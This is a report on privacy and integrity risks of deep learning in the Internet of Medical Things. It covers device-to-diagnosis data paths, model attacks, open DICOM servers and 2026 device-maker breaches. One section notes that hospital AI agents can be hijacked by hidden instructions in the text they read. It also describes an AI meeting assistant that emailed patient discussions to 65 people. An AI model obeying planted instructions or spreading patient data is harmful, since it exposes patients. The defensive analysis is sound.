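# Privacy Risks of Deep Learning in the Internet of Medical Things: Data Theft, Attribute Inference and Altered Diagnoses

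## How patient data travels from a connected device to a diagnostic model

The Internet of Medical Things (IoMT) consists of medical devices and sensors that send patient data over a network, and the servers that store and analyse it. Much of the analysis now uses deep learning, a kind of artificial intelligence that learns from many earlier examples to find patterns in heart traces, glucose readings and scans. This can help doctors catch disease they would otherwise miss. The IoMT also spreads intimate records across many computers, where a thief can copy them. A model can reveal facts about the patients whose data it was trained on, and anyone who can alter a scan or signal before it reaches the model may be able to change the diagnosis.

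*Navigating Challenges and Harnessing Opportunities* (2025), a survey of deep learning in the IoMT, uses a broad definition that includes any device that can retrieve data from the human body or that monitors, controls or manages bodily functions. Wearables include heart patches, smartwatches and glucose sensors that send a reading to the patient's phone every few minutes. Implants such as pacemakers usually send data through a small transmitter in the patient's home. Bedside monitors in hospitals track pulse, breathing and blood oxygen and send the readings to a central station on the ward. Imaging machines (CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound) produce much larger files, but only when a patient comes in for a scan. Some devices also deliver treatment, so a false glucose reading in an automated insulin system can lead to a wrong dose without a doctor checking it.

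Some devices run the model locally and transmit only the results, which saves network capacity and leaves less raw data on remote servers. Others send all their readings to the manufacturer, which runs the model.

### One patient's heartbeat, from patch to report

The Zio patch is one of the devices that send all the data they record. Its maker, the San Francisco company iRhythm, has delivered more than twelve million patient reports since 2009. The path the data takes from the patient's chest to the report is unusually well documented.

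When a doctor suspects an intermittent irregular heart rhythm, clinic staff stick the patch to the patient's chest and register the patient on ZioSuite, the company's web portal. Registration links the patient's name, sex and date of birth to the serial number on the device's box. The patch then records a single-channel electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, for up to 14 days. According to iRhythm's annual report for 2025, a typical recording contains about 1.5 million heartbeats. Patients who feel a flutter or a dizzy spell can press a button on the patch and describe the episode in a paper diary or the myZio app.

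Patients then take the patch off and post it back with the data it has recorded. When doctors want data sooner, a different model, the Zio AT, sends it while the patient is wearing the patch to a gateway slightly larger than a smartphone, which forwards it to the cloud over the mobile network.

iRhythm's *Zio ECG Utilization Service (ZEUS) System Instructions for Use* sets out what happens next. The company downloads the recording, checks that the data is intact and runs it through ZEUS, its analysis software. A deep learning algorithm labels the trace with any of 14 rhythms, from normal sinus rhythm to ventricular fibrillation. Certified cardiographic technicians review all of the algorithm's output, reclassify what they think it got wrong, and generate a PDF report of preliminary findings. The doctor opens the report on ZioSuite, edits the findings or agrees with them, and signs. The diagnosis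 is the doctor's, made with the patient's history and symptoms in view. iRhythm warns against using the service for patients in critical care, because the report would come too late for them.

The technicians have many errors to correct. iRhythm tested the algorithm alone, before any human correction, against annotations that two technicians had made and a heart specialist had confirmed. For the group of fast atrial rhythms that includes atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, the algorithm caught 90.40% of real episodes (its sensitivity). Only 72.75% of the episodes it flagged were real (its positive predictive value), so more than a quarter of those flags were wrong. For ventricular rhythms, nearly a third were wrong. iRhythm had also enriched the test recordings with arrhythmias, so the share of false flags could well be higher in everyday recordings,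 where real episodes are rarer.

### Where the copies rest

Each of these steps leaves data behind. The manual, the annual report and two iRhythm privacy notices help show where: the *Patient Notice* (2024), for European patients, and the *HIPAA Notice of Privacy Practices* (2021), named after the main US health privacy law.

| Place | What rests there |
|---|---|
| The patch | Up to 14 days of ECG, with the moments when the patient pressed the button |
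| ZioSuite portal | Name, date of birth, address, prescribing doctor, patch serial number and, later, the report |
| iRhythm's cloud, on outside providers' servers | The full ECG, the algorithm's labels and the technicians' corrections |
| myZio app or paper diary | Symptoms and activities, by date and time |
| The clinic | Downloaded PDFs, the copy in the electronic health record, reports opened in ZioSuite's mobile apps |
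| Business applications for billing, at iRhythm and its contractors | Identity, contact and insurance details, and the claim for the test |
| Insurers and Medicare, the US public programme | The claim and whatever supports it |
| Business applications for customer support | Enquiries and complaints, sometimes with a call recording |
| AI development environment | Heart rhythm data and clinical markers, held apart from names |
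| Research and analytics datasets | Records stripped of identifying details |

Billing routinely sends identity and insurance details outside the clinical system, which a patient is unlikely to have in mind when putting on the patch. About 83% of iRhythm's revenue in 2025 came through insurers and other third-party payers, and the company uses outside vendors for parts of its billing and collections. These details are sensitive even without the heart recording, because they show that a named person wore a heart monitor.

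When European recordings go to the United States for analysis, iRhythm labels them with the patch's serial number instead of the patient's name. This pseudonymisation protects the patient only as long as nobody holds both the recording and the list that matches serial numbers to names. Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of thousands impacted by data breach at biosensor firm iRhythm* that in June 2026 intruders took names and device serial numbers together from business applications that third parties host for iRhythm. The company says the incident did not affect its clinical systems.

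Some patient data remains in use after the diagnosis. iRhythm has collected almost three billion hours of curated heartbeat data and uses recordings to improve its algorithms. It tells European patients that it extracts the rhythm data and processes it in a separate environment from their identifying details. In the risk section of its annual report, it warns investors that de-identified data "may be re-identifiable". Both statements can be true, because removing the name from a two-week heart recording does not change the recording itself.

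### The path of a hospital scan

A scan takes a shorter route, and more of it lies inside the hospital. For a chest CT, the scanner first fetches the patient's name and identification number from the hospital's scheduling system, so that nobody has to type them in. It then produces a stack of cross-sectional images and saves them in DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images. A DICOM file contains the pixels and a header, which typically holds the patient's name, date of birth and identification number along with the scan date and the scanner's settings. Zio recordings, by contrast, can travel under a serial number.

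The scanner sends the files to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores the hospital's images and delivers them to radiologists' screens. If the hospital uses an AI tool, the PACS or a routing program forwards a copy to it. The tool may run on a server in the building or in a vendor's cloud. Before sending files to the cloud, the hospital often strips or replaces their headers. The tool returns its result to the PACS, perhaps as an outline around a suspicious nodule or a flag that moves the case up the reading list. A radiologist reads the images alongside that result and signs a report, which goes into the patient's health record.

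Copies of one scan can sit on the scanner's disk, in the PACS and its backups, on viewing workstations, on the router, with the AI vendor, and on any disc or behind any download link given to the patient. A hospital that contributes images to research creates another copy.

### What the model does with the data

A deep learning model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. For an ECG, the input is a list of voltages and the output is a score for each possible rhythm. Developers train the model to produce these scores instead of writing rules such as "irregular spacing between beats suggests atrial fibrillation".

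During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of ECG that an expert has already labelled, compares the model's output with the label, and measures the error. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

new parameter = old parameter − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that parameter)

The set of slopes is called the gradient. The program repeats the step over many recordings until the errors stop shrinking. Researchers trained an early network of this kind on ECGs and found that it outperformed six individual cardiologists, according to NIH, the US medical research agency. iRhythm built the algorithm into its service.

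Use is simpler. The parameters stay fixed, a new patient's recording goes through the calculation once, and scores come out. The two phases expose patients differently. A patient whose recording the model merely classifies leaves no trace in the parameters. A patient whose recording helped to train it has nudged those parameters, by a tiny amount, and the nudge goes wherever the model goes. One person can be in both positions, first as a patient to diagnose and later, if the company keeps the recording for development, as training data. (In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates while the records stay at home.)

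A classifier usually gives a confidence score for each possible label. For one stretch of ECG, it might return 0.91 for atrial fibrillation, 0.06 for sinus rhythm and 0.03 for everything else. In many models, the scores add up to 1. They look like probabilities, but a score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of being right only if the developers have checked the scores against outcomes and adjusted them to match. The developers also set a threshold that turns scores into decisions. A low threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The scores carry more information than the label does, and an attacker can use it. Scores of 0.91 and 0.99 both produce the label "atrial fibrillation", but the difference between them may reveal something about how the model was built or whose data was used to train it.

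With **black-box access**, an attacker can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but nothing inside it. With **white-box access**, the attacker has the parameters, for instance from a stolen file or a published model, and can calculate exactly how a small change to the input would change the model's score. *Navigating Challenges and Harnessing Opportunities* notes that doctors complain that deep learning models are "black boxes". They mean that the models' reasoning is hard to explain, which can be true even when an attacker has every parameter.

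An ordinary ZioSuite login gives less than black-box access to the algorithm, because the doctor cannot upload a chosen signal and the report contains rhythms and ECG strips that technicians have already reviewed. Someone could perhaps attach a patch to a signal generator and mail it in, but each test would require a new prescription. An AI tool that accepts image files over the internet and returns scores within seconds is much easier to attack.

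Researchers grade diagnostic models, and many attacks on them, by the **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that the test scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0.

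Say three patients with atrial fibrillation score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four patients without it score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes twelve pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient scores higher in ten of them, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

This does not mean that 83% of diagnoses are right. AUC does not account for how rare a condition is. A test that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people would typically have an AUC above 0.9. Among 1,000 people of whom 20 are ill, it would flag 18 of the ill and 98 of the healthy, so about five in six flags would be false. AUC can also understate the risk of a privacy attack. Because it averages over everyone, an attack can score barely above 0.5 and still yield near-certain inferences about a handful of patients.

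### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality concerns who sees the data, while integrity concerns whether the data and the diagnosis based on it are correct. The two can fail separately. A thief who copies a PACS archive breaches confidentiality but leaves every scan correct. Integrity can fail without an attacker, through a simple typing error. iRhythm warns that registering a patient under the wrong serial number may lead to misdiagnosis, because the report may then contain the wrong data.

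Data theft and data alteration also need different protection. Encryption prevents someone who steals the disk from reading a recording, but it cannot show that the recording belongs to the patient named on the report. Integrity checks can reveal that a file has changed since the patch wrote it, but they don't stop anyone from reading it.

An intruder who steals an account that can open scans on a PACS may also be able to delete or replace them, depending on how the hospital has set its permissions. Someone who breaks in to steal records can therefore end up able to change a diagnosis, and the hospital may not know for a while whether data was stolen or altered.

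## Who might attack, what access they need and what they want

Most people who steal health records want money. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), from the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, covers 1,438 breaches at healthcare organisations. Outsiders were behind 81% of them and insiders behind 19%. Money was a motive in 99% and espionage in 2% (one breach can have two motives).

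Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised person. The 1,438 breaches would therefore not include an intruder who changed a scan but copied nothing. They probably wouldn't include a customer who worked out from a model's scores whose records had trained it either, because no missing file or ransom note would reveal the attack. Although the figures are good evidence about thieves, we can learn little from them about anyone else who might attack the path from device to diagnosis.

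### What each attacker starts with

Extortion groups start with a telephone and what they can find online about a hospital's staff. They copy records, or lock the hospital's computers with ransomware, and demand payment. Jones (2026) reported in *Threat groups ramp up social-engineering attacks against healthcare sector* that a group called ShinyHunters was phoning healthcare workers and using fake medical-themed web addresses to get their passwords. Social-engineering attacks, which work by deceiving people, had hit more than a dozen members of the sector's threat-sharing centre in about two months. Disruption gives these groups leverage because a hospital cannot go long without access to its scans. Even so, 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data across all industries did not pay, and the median payment was $139,875.

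Insiders already have a login, and hospitals restrict their access only loosely. In *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven explains that ward workstations stay logged in for a whole shift. Many hospitals also have "break-glass" access, which opens any record in an emergency and is reviewed only afterwards. An employee might look up a neighbour's record or sell a celebrity's. Many insider incidents are mistakes, though. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Verizon*, an article on the same data, sending information to the wrong recipient accounted for around 40% of the healthcare incidents with a human cause.

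A user of a diagnostic model has an account and black-box access. Curious users may want a fact about one person, while dishonest ones may want a copy of the model or a false diagnosis to support an insurance claim. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, describe how an attacker can send many queries, train an imitation on the answers, and use it to find altered inputs that will fool the original. Black-box access can therefore become a rough substitute for white-box access.

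A partner in federated learning has more access, because it holds the shared model, including its parameters. Whoever runs the central server may also see every hospital's updates, depending on the design. A partner could try to recover another hospital's records or corrupt the model. Hospitals under contract with each other have little reason to do either, so the attacker seems more likely to be an outsider who has broken into one of them.

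Vendors hold patient data lawfully and often hold the model too. They might keep data longer than a hospital expects or use it for a purpose that patients never considered. Others can also gain access through vendors. Third parties played some part in 32% of healthcare breaches.

States have the money and time for long attacks, and may be interested in only a few patients. An intelligence service could value information about a general's or minister's heart condition more than a million insurance numbers. In a conflict, a state might want to stop hospitals from working. Espionage accounts for 2% of healthcare breaches in Verizon's data, compared with 71% of breaches at utilities, but the healthcare figure may be too low because competent spies are less likely than extortionists to leave evidence.

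### The attacks and the access they need

| Attack | Point on the data path | Access needed | What the attacker gains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Any stored copy: business applications, PACS, clinic, vendor | A login, an unpatched server or an employee to deceive | Records to ransom, sell or exploit | Real incidents, many of them |
| Membership inference | The trained model | Black-box access and the target's record, or something close to it | Whether that patient's data trained the model | Research only |
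| Attribute inference | The model's output, or health data that someone has shared | Black-box access or a copy of the data, usually with some known facts about the patient | An undisclosed fact, such as a diagnosis | Research only |
| Reconstruction | The model, or the updates in federated learning | Usually white-box access or sight of the updates | All or part of a training record | Research only |
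| Altered input | Anywhere between the sensor or scanner and the model | The ability to change a file or signal; knowledge of the model helps | A chosen wrong diagnosis | Research only |
| Poisoning | The training data, or updates to a shared model | The ability to contribute data or updates | A model that fails generally, or only when a trigger appears | Research only |

For attacks on medical models, "research only" means that no attack outside research has come to light. If someone had altered a patient's scan, the resulting error might well have been recorded as an ordinary misdiagnosis.

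The attacks in the table can also enable one another. A theft can supply the model file or PACS login that other attacks require, and a stolen ECG is the kind of record that a membership test needs. Poisoning is somewhat different because the attacker only needs to get bad examples into a dataset that the developers trust, and doesn't need access to the hospital that later uses the model.

### Why small devices are hard to secure

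A hospital server can run security software, keep detailed logs and install updates overnight, but a glucose sensor can do almost none of this. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues, 2026) lists strict limits on the computing power, memory, battery life and bandwidth of connected devices, and notes that these rule out many standard privacy protections. Ordinary encryption is usually practical, but methods that need more computation, such as calculating on encrypted data, can be far too slow for a chip that has to run for months on a tiny battery. An attacker who cannot read a device's data may still be able to drain its battery with repeated connection requests.

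Medical devices also stay in use for a long time. A pacemaker can remain in a patient's chest for ten years or more, and hospitals often keep a scanner for about as long. Designers therefore have to guess what attackers will be able to do a decade later. A scanner's operating system may also lose its vendor's support well before the scanner wears out.

Medical devices are also slow to patch. When someone finds a flaw, the manufacturer has to write a fix, check that the device still treats patients safely, and get the fix onto machines in hospitals and homes. The hospital may have to take a scanner out of service to install it, and a failed update on an implant could mean surgery. Even organisations with ordinary computers are slow. Verizon found that in 2025, organisations across all industries fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already exploited by attackers,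 down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers now exploit some new flaws within hours, according to The HIPAA Journal, and healthcare's many old systems give them longer to do it.

The patient's phone adds a computer that neither the hospital nor the device maker controls. In 2008, Preuveneers worked on a phone assistant for people with diabetes. When Zorz asked him which of its security assumptions he would drop first, he chose the assumption that the phone is a trusted personal device. He worries less about theft of the phone than about the dozens of other apps running on it.

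An attacker who breaks into one heart patch gets one heart recording, so this is a poor way to steal data in bulk. Weak devices matter more when an attacker wants to change a particular patient's readings, or to use a forgotten bedside monitor as a foothold in the hospital's network. The standard Zio patch gives a remote attacker little to attack because it is returned by post, while the Zio AT is more exposed because it has a gateway.

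### Two attacks on the Zio path

In June 2026, intruders got into iRhythm's business applications by deceiving someone. Greig reports that they had access from June 3 to June 8. They downloaded names, addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, serial numbers, insurance numbers and dates of service, then demanded payment for not publishing the data. OffSeq's *HHS Filing Puts iRhythm Data Breach Toll at 8.2 Million* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 8.2 million. iRhythm has delivered a little over twelve million reports since 2009, so the thieves may have details of a large share of everyone who has ever worn one of its patches.

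The attack took no knowledge of hearts or of deep learning. The thieves never needed to go near the algorithm.

A user might also attack the system without breaking in. Suppose iRhythm let people upload an ECG and see the algorithm's scores, which an ordinary ZioSuite account does not allow. A user who wanted to know whether a colleague's recording helped train the algorithm could upload it and look for unusually confident scores, since models are often more confident about examples they trained on. To judge what counts as unusual, the user would probably have to train several comparable models, and the result would only be a probability that this one person's recording was used.

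A firm "yes" would tell the user only that the colleague once wore a Zio patch. The June thieves learned the same thing about millions of people, with names attached. The user also needed the colleague's ECG to begin with, and the ECG reveals more than the answer does. Membership inference seems to gain an attacker little against a large general-purpose model like this one. It gains much more when membership in the training group is itself a secret. If developers trained a model only on patients of an HIV clinic, finding that someone's record was in the training data would amount to a diagnosis.

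A user who wants a false result also has an easier option. A patient who hopes to hide an irregular heartbeat from an employer can ask a healthy friend to wear the patch, and the algorithm would then correctly analyze the friend's heartbeat instead of the patient's.

### What AI agents change

Several attacks in the table used to require a specialist. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) tested whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code on their own, could do this work. Each agent received a trained clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions for four tests. Two tests altered patients' measurements to push the model towards a wrong answer, one was a membership inference attack, and one checked whether the model's confidence matched real outcomes. The agent had to write all the code, combine the results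 into a security score out of 100 and file a report in at most 40 rounds of commands.

Eniolade used six versions of the task, three with breast cancer data and three with data on deaths in intensive care. Three agents attempted each version three times, which makes 54 runs.

| Agent | Runs with a perfect score | Rounds of commands per run | Total cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 3 to 9 | about $12 |
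| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 3 to 28 | about $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 4 to 40 | about $27 |

Each run cost 44 cents with GPT-4.1 and 67 cents with Claude. Claude took about 25 minutes to get through all six versions, which Eniolade compares with weeks for a manual audit. Five of GPT-4o's seven failures occurred because it ended the session before writing the report file.

The agents carried out the membership attack correctly, but it found almost nothing. Eniolade's scoring formula implies that the attack was right at most 52% of the time in the reference results, compared with 50% for random guessing. Stronger versions exist, and Eniolade cites work showing that this one underestimates leakage. The altered inputs did far more damage. They cut the AUC of an unprotected breast cancer model by 0.996, so that it ranked almost every pair of patients in the wrong order. This drop overstates the danger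 of subtle changes, because the attack could shift every raw measurement by 0.15. That is tiny for the area of a cell nucleus but more than the average value of its smoothness, which is about 0.1.

The study is better evidence about auditing than about criminal attacks, because a hospital can provide its own model and patient data, while an attacker has to obtain them first. The instructions also spelled out each method, and the models were simple statistical classifiers, not deep learning models. However, the agents were not new. The OpenAI versions dated from November 2024 and April 2025, and current ones can do much more.

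Breaking into a network is a different skill, and AI models improved at it very quickly in 2026. In April, the UK AI Security Institute reported the first AI model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models could take over a simulated company network without human help, even though it had strong controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median ransom in Verizon's data would pay for more than 800 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

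The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using the same models should not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team may matter most. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Agents seem to have become much better at breaking into networks without becoming much better at avoiding detection. If so, a hospital that watches its network closely still has a decent chance of catching one, but many hospitals don't, and few have a network as well built as the one in the test.

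Criminals have so far used AI mostly for known attack techniques. Verizon found that the median attacker in its AI data had sought help with 15 documented techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed used techniques that are rare in existing malware. This fits an increase in the number and speed of ordinary attacks better than a shift to unusual ones.

Hospitals are also adopting AI agents. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of health industry leaders said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. Imprivata, which sells digital security, commissioned the survey. An agent with access to health records is in much the same position as an employee, and an outsider may be able to hijack it by hiding instructions in text that it reads. It can also do harm without an attacker. In Ontario in 2024, an AI meeting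 assistant joined a hospital physicians' call through an old calendar invitation, transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom had left the hospital.

### Ranking attacks by feasibility and harm

Ranking attacks by feasibility alone would put theft at the top and leave altered diagnoses near the bottom. Ranking by harm alone might put a false glucose reading in an automated insulin system first, since it could kill someone. A hospital deciding where to spend money needs both:

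expected harm = chance that someone tries × chance that it works × number of people affected × harm to each

For theft, there is decent evidence on the first three terms. For attacks demonstrated only in research, nobody knows the first term, and a laboratory success rate is at best a guide to the second, because researchers usually start with access that an attacker would have to gain. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing attacks than for producing a number.

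The access an attack requires should count most in judging its feasibility. An attack that needs the model file does not threaten a hospital if nobody can reach that file, even if the attack works 99% of the time. Motive also matters, as does whether there is an easier way to get the same result, such as having a friend wear the patch. An attack should rank low if nobody would pay for it and an easy substitute exists, however well it works in the laboratory.

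The number of victims can be a misleading measure of an attack's harm. Unlike a stolen insurance number, which is a nuisance the insurer can fix, a leaked psychiatric history can't be replaced. A wrong diagnosis may do more damage than either, even if it affects only one patient. Undetected attacks deserve extra weight because they keep doing harm. For example, a poisoned model could misread scans at every hospital that uses it until someone finds out.

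Such a ranking also goes out of date. AI agents have made expertise easier to get, so any attack that a hospital ranked low because few people could carry it out should now move up. Attacks that depend on having a patient's ECG or a place in a training partnership can stay where they are until someone steals that data or access, because expertise alone doesn't provide either.

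## How medical records are stolen from devices, image servers and cloud services

Some medical records are easy to steal because the computer that holds them doesn't require a login. Others are protected by a login, and the thief gets in by deceiving an employee, as happened at iRhythm. Even when no thief is involved, a device can send data to the wrong place.

### Image servers open to the internet

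A program that wants something from a DICOM server, such as a PACS, first requests a connection, called an association. If the server accepts, the program can send it commands. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, describe five:

| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| C-ECHO | Tests whether the server is responding |
| C-FIND | Searches the archive, for example by patient name or date, and returns a list of matches |
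| C-GET | Downloads the matching files |
| C-MOVE | Makes the server send the matching files to another computer |
| C-STORE | Adds a file to the archive |

An AI tool that fetches a chest CT may use the same commands as a thief, and the DICOM standard doesn't require the server to distinguish between them. The connection request has a field for a username and password or some other proof of identity, but the field is optional and servers may ignore it. Programs also give a short name called an application entity title, and some servers accept only names on an approved list. This is weak protection because the names are sent unencrypted and anyone can enter another program's name. The standard also doesn't require stricter permission for downloading an archive than for testing a connection.

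DICOM dates from 1993, when most medical image traffic stayed inside the hospital. The standard was meant to connect equipment from different manufacturers, and compulsory passwords would probably have made that harder. It now supports encryption and several login methods, but products tend to leave them off. Yaben and colleagues installed four PACS servers and two viewers from five vendors. None of the six required clients to authenticate, and most started an unencrypted server by default. The researchers had switched off the test computer's firewall. In a real clinic, a firewall may be the only barrier between the server and the internet, and opening it so a colleague can view scans from home may expose the server to anyone online.

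To find out how often this happens, the team at the Technical University of Denmark scanned the internet's standard (IPv4) addresses three times in January 2026. Their program tried five network ports that DICOM software commonly uses. It requested an association without giving a username and, if the server accepted, sent the connection test. It never searched for patients or downloaded files.

The program got DICOM replies from 6,646 addresses, but many of these were not medical servers. Security researchers run decoys called honeypots, which imitate vulnerable systems to see who attacks them, and some monitoring networks respond to almost anything. The team excluded 1,419 addresses that offered DICOM on more than three of the five ports, 1,194 whose replies lacked an identifier the standard requires, and a few with other oddities. Some failed more than one check. In total, the team removed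 2,625 addresses, or 39% of those that replied.

Of the remaining 4,021, only 42 refused the connection. The other 3,979 accepted it without encryption or proof of identity, then carried out the test command. Of those, 1,551 ran software with publicly known flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely.

The true number could be higher, because the scan missed servers on unusual ports and the filter may have discarded some real ones. It could also be a little lower, because a few honeypots (decoy servers) may have passed the filter. While warning vendors, the team learned of 147 honeypots imitating one imaging product.

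The scan doesn't show how many of the 3,979 servers hold real patients' images. The team traced five to hospitals and several more to clinics. They cite an earlier scan by a researcher named Yazdanmehr that did retrieve records, a practice they criticise on ethical grounds. It found 3,806 open servers exposing more than 16 million personal records. Because the two server counts are so close, many of the 3,979 probably hold real data too.

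There is much less evidence that criminals are collecting this data. Yaben and colleagues ran two honeypots for 324 days, each stocked with 50 fake patients. They recorded 15 searches that requested the entire patient list, from just three sources, and all 15 succeeded. Nobody downloaded an image. Twelve of the searches came from an academic institution whose website describes its scans as non-malicious. The team suspects that more capable attackers recognised the decoys and left, which is plausible, since the search engine Shodan had labelled both as honeypots. It may also be that few criminals bother with image servers when a company's customer database can hold millions of names and insurance numbers.

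Warning the owners achieved little. The team rescanned the vulnerable servers in April, before sending any warnings, and about half had disappeared. Most of these had probably changed address or been temporary. In May, after the warnings, fewer than 5% of the changes since April had made a server meaningfully safer, and the team could not tell whether the warnings had caused those improvements. Most vendors were resistant or sceptical; some blamed their customers for setting the software up wrongly, and one filed the team's report as spam.

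### A patient monitor that contacts an outside address

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that tracks heart rhythm, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing. Contec, a Chinese company, sells it in the United States and the European Union, and resellers sell it under their own brands. In *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA reports what it found in three versions of the monitor's software.

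When it starts up, the monitor tries to reach a fixed internet address that belongs to a university, not a hospital or device maker. CISA built a simulated network with a computer at that address, connected the monitor's sensors and entered a fake patient. The monitor immediately began sending the patient's details and readings to that computer.

CISA also found a function that could fetch files from the same address and overwrite the monitor's own programs without checking the files or recording the changes. The agency called this a backdoor, a hidden way into a device, and considered it very unlikely to be an ordinary update system. Contec sent CISA two revised versions of the software in late 2024, but both still contained the function.

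The security firm Claroty took apart one of the monitors and reached a different view of the motive. According to its report, *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, the address is printed in Contec's manual, with instructions for hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. If a hospital does this, the readings should stay in the building. Otherwise, the monitor tries to connect to the same address on the public internet. Claroty could trigger the file-replacing function only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was starting up.

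Claroty's explanation seems more likely, since a company planting a secret channel would be unlikely to publish the address. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the patient, because the readings can leave the hospital in either case.

It is not clear that anyone ever received them. CISA saw monitors try to reach the university's address but did not see them exchange data with it. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), a notice from the US regulator of medical devices, lists no known incidents, injuries or deaths. At first there was no fix, and the FDA told hospitals to unplug the network cable or, if they relied on remote monitoring, to stop using the device. In July 2025 Contec released a patch that makes the monitor safer by removing networking altogether, so staff can now read the patient's vital signs only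 in the room.

### The companies behind the devices

Thieves stole customer records from three large medical device makers between April and June 2026. Such records can cover everyone who has ever used a company's products, whereas an open image server exposes the patients of one clinic or hospital, and a faulty monitor exposes the patient connected to it.

| Company | Period of access | What the thieves got into | People affected | Data taken |
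|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic | April | Corporate IT systems | 3,834,294 | Names, contact details, dates of birth, Social Security numbers, health-related details |
| Boston Scientific | May 7–12 | Cloud business applications | 177,789 | Names, addresses, dates of birth, Social Security and other government ID numbers, medical and insurance information |
| iRhythm | June 3–8 | Business applications hosted by other companies | 8,179,772 | Names, contact details, dates of birth, account and insurance numbers, device serial numbers, dates of service |

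iRhythm discovered the intrusion on June 8 and received the extortion demand the next day. A week later it told investors, in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), that the attacker had used social engineering and that the incident did not involve its devices, clinical systems or connections to customers. The company does not keep patients' payment card or bank account details. It gave no number of victims, but judged the incident important enough to report because of the volume of data.

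iRhythm began notifying US states of the breach in October, and the first notices covered only each state's own residents. Greig reported 298,647 people affected in Texas and 69,526 in South Carolina, and a company spokesperson declined to give a total. The attorney general of Oregon then listed 8,179,772 victims in total, according to The HIPAA Journal's *iRhythm Data Breach Affects 8.2 Million Individuals* (2026). The breach was not yet on the federal list kept by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It was there by October 29, according to OffSeq, whose machine-written entry summarises a report by the news site SecurityWeek and gives a rounded figure of 8.18 million. Oregon's list is therefore the better source for the exact number.

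About 8 million people have used iRhythm's devices, and The HIPAA Journal infers that the thieves reached data on the entire customer base. The company has delivered 12 million reports, which is consistent with 8 million users if many of them wore a patch more than once.

At Boston Scientific, which makes heart and nerve implants among other products, the attackers used voice phishing: they talked their way in by phone. The company noticed on May 12, five days after the theft began, but notified regulators in Texas and California only in November. Markovic (2026), in *Boston Scientific hit by vishing attack impacting 177,789 people*, takes the national total from a breach-tracking site. The Texas filing covers 12,269 people. (A separate attack in August disrupted the company's shipments but did not affect patient data.)

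How attackers got into Medtronic, whose products include pacemakers and insulin pumps, is less clear. Arghire (2026), in *Medtronic Data Breach Impacts 3.8 Million People*, reports that the extortion group ShinyHunters accessed the company's corporate IT systems, but doesn't explain how. The group may have deceived staff by phone, which would fit its recent attacks on healthcare. ShinyHunters claimed to have more than 9 million records, while Medtronic later notified 3.8 million people. The figures may differ because one patient can have several records, and extortionists have a reason to cite the larger number. The group later removed Medtronic from its leak site, which Arghire takes as a sign that the company might have paid.

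The iRhythm theft was the largest of the three, but the data taken from the other two companies may be more useful for fraud. It includes Social Security numbers, which Americans use to open bank accounts and can rarely change. The iRhythm thieves instead took serial numbers, which could be used to identify the patients in any pseudonymised heart recordings that leaked later.

A patient's records can also leak from a company the patient has never heard of. Aesto, in Alabama, archives old records for clinics that are changing computer systems. Greig (2026), in *Health data of more than 9.5 million people leaked from Aesto*, reports that intruders were inside its Amazon-hosted cloud storage from December 2 to December 18, 2025. They took medical information, Social Security numbers and financial account numbers belonging to patients of at least 30 healthcare organisations. A clinic that moves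 to a better protected system can still have its patients' data stolen if a copy of its old records stays in an archive elsewhere.

### What the breach totals leave out

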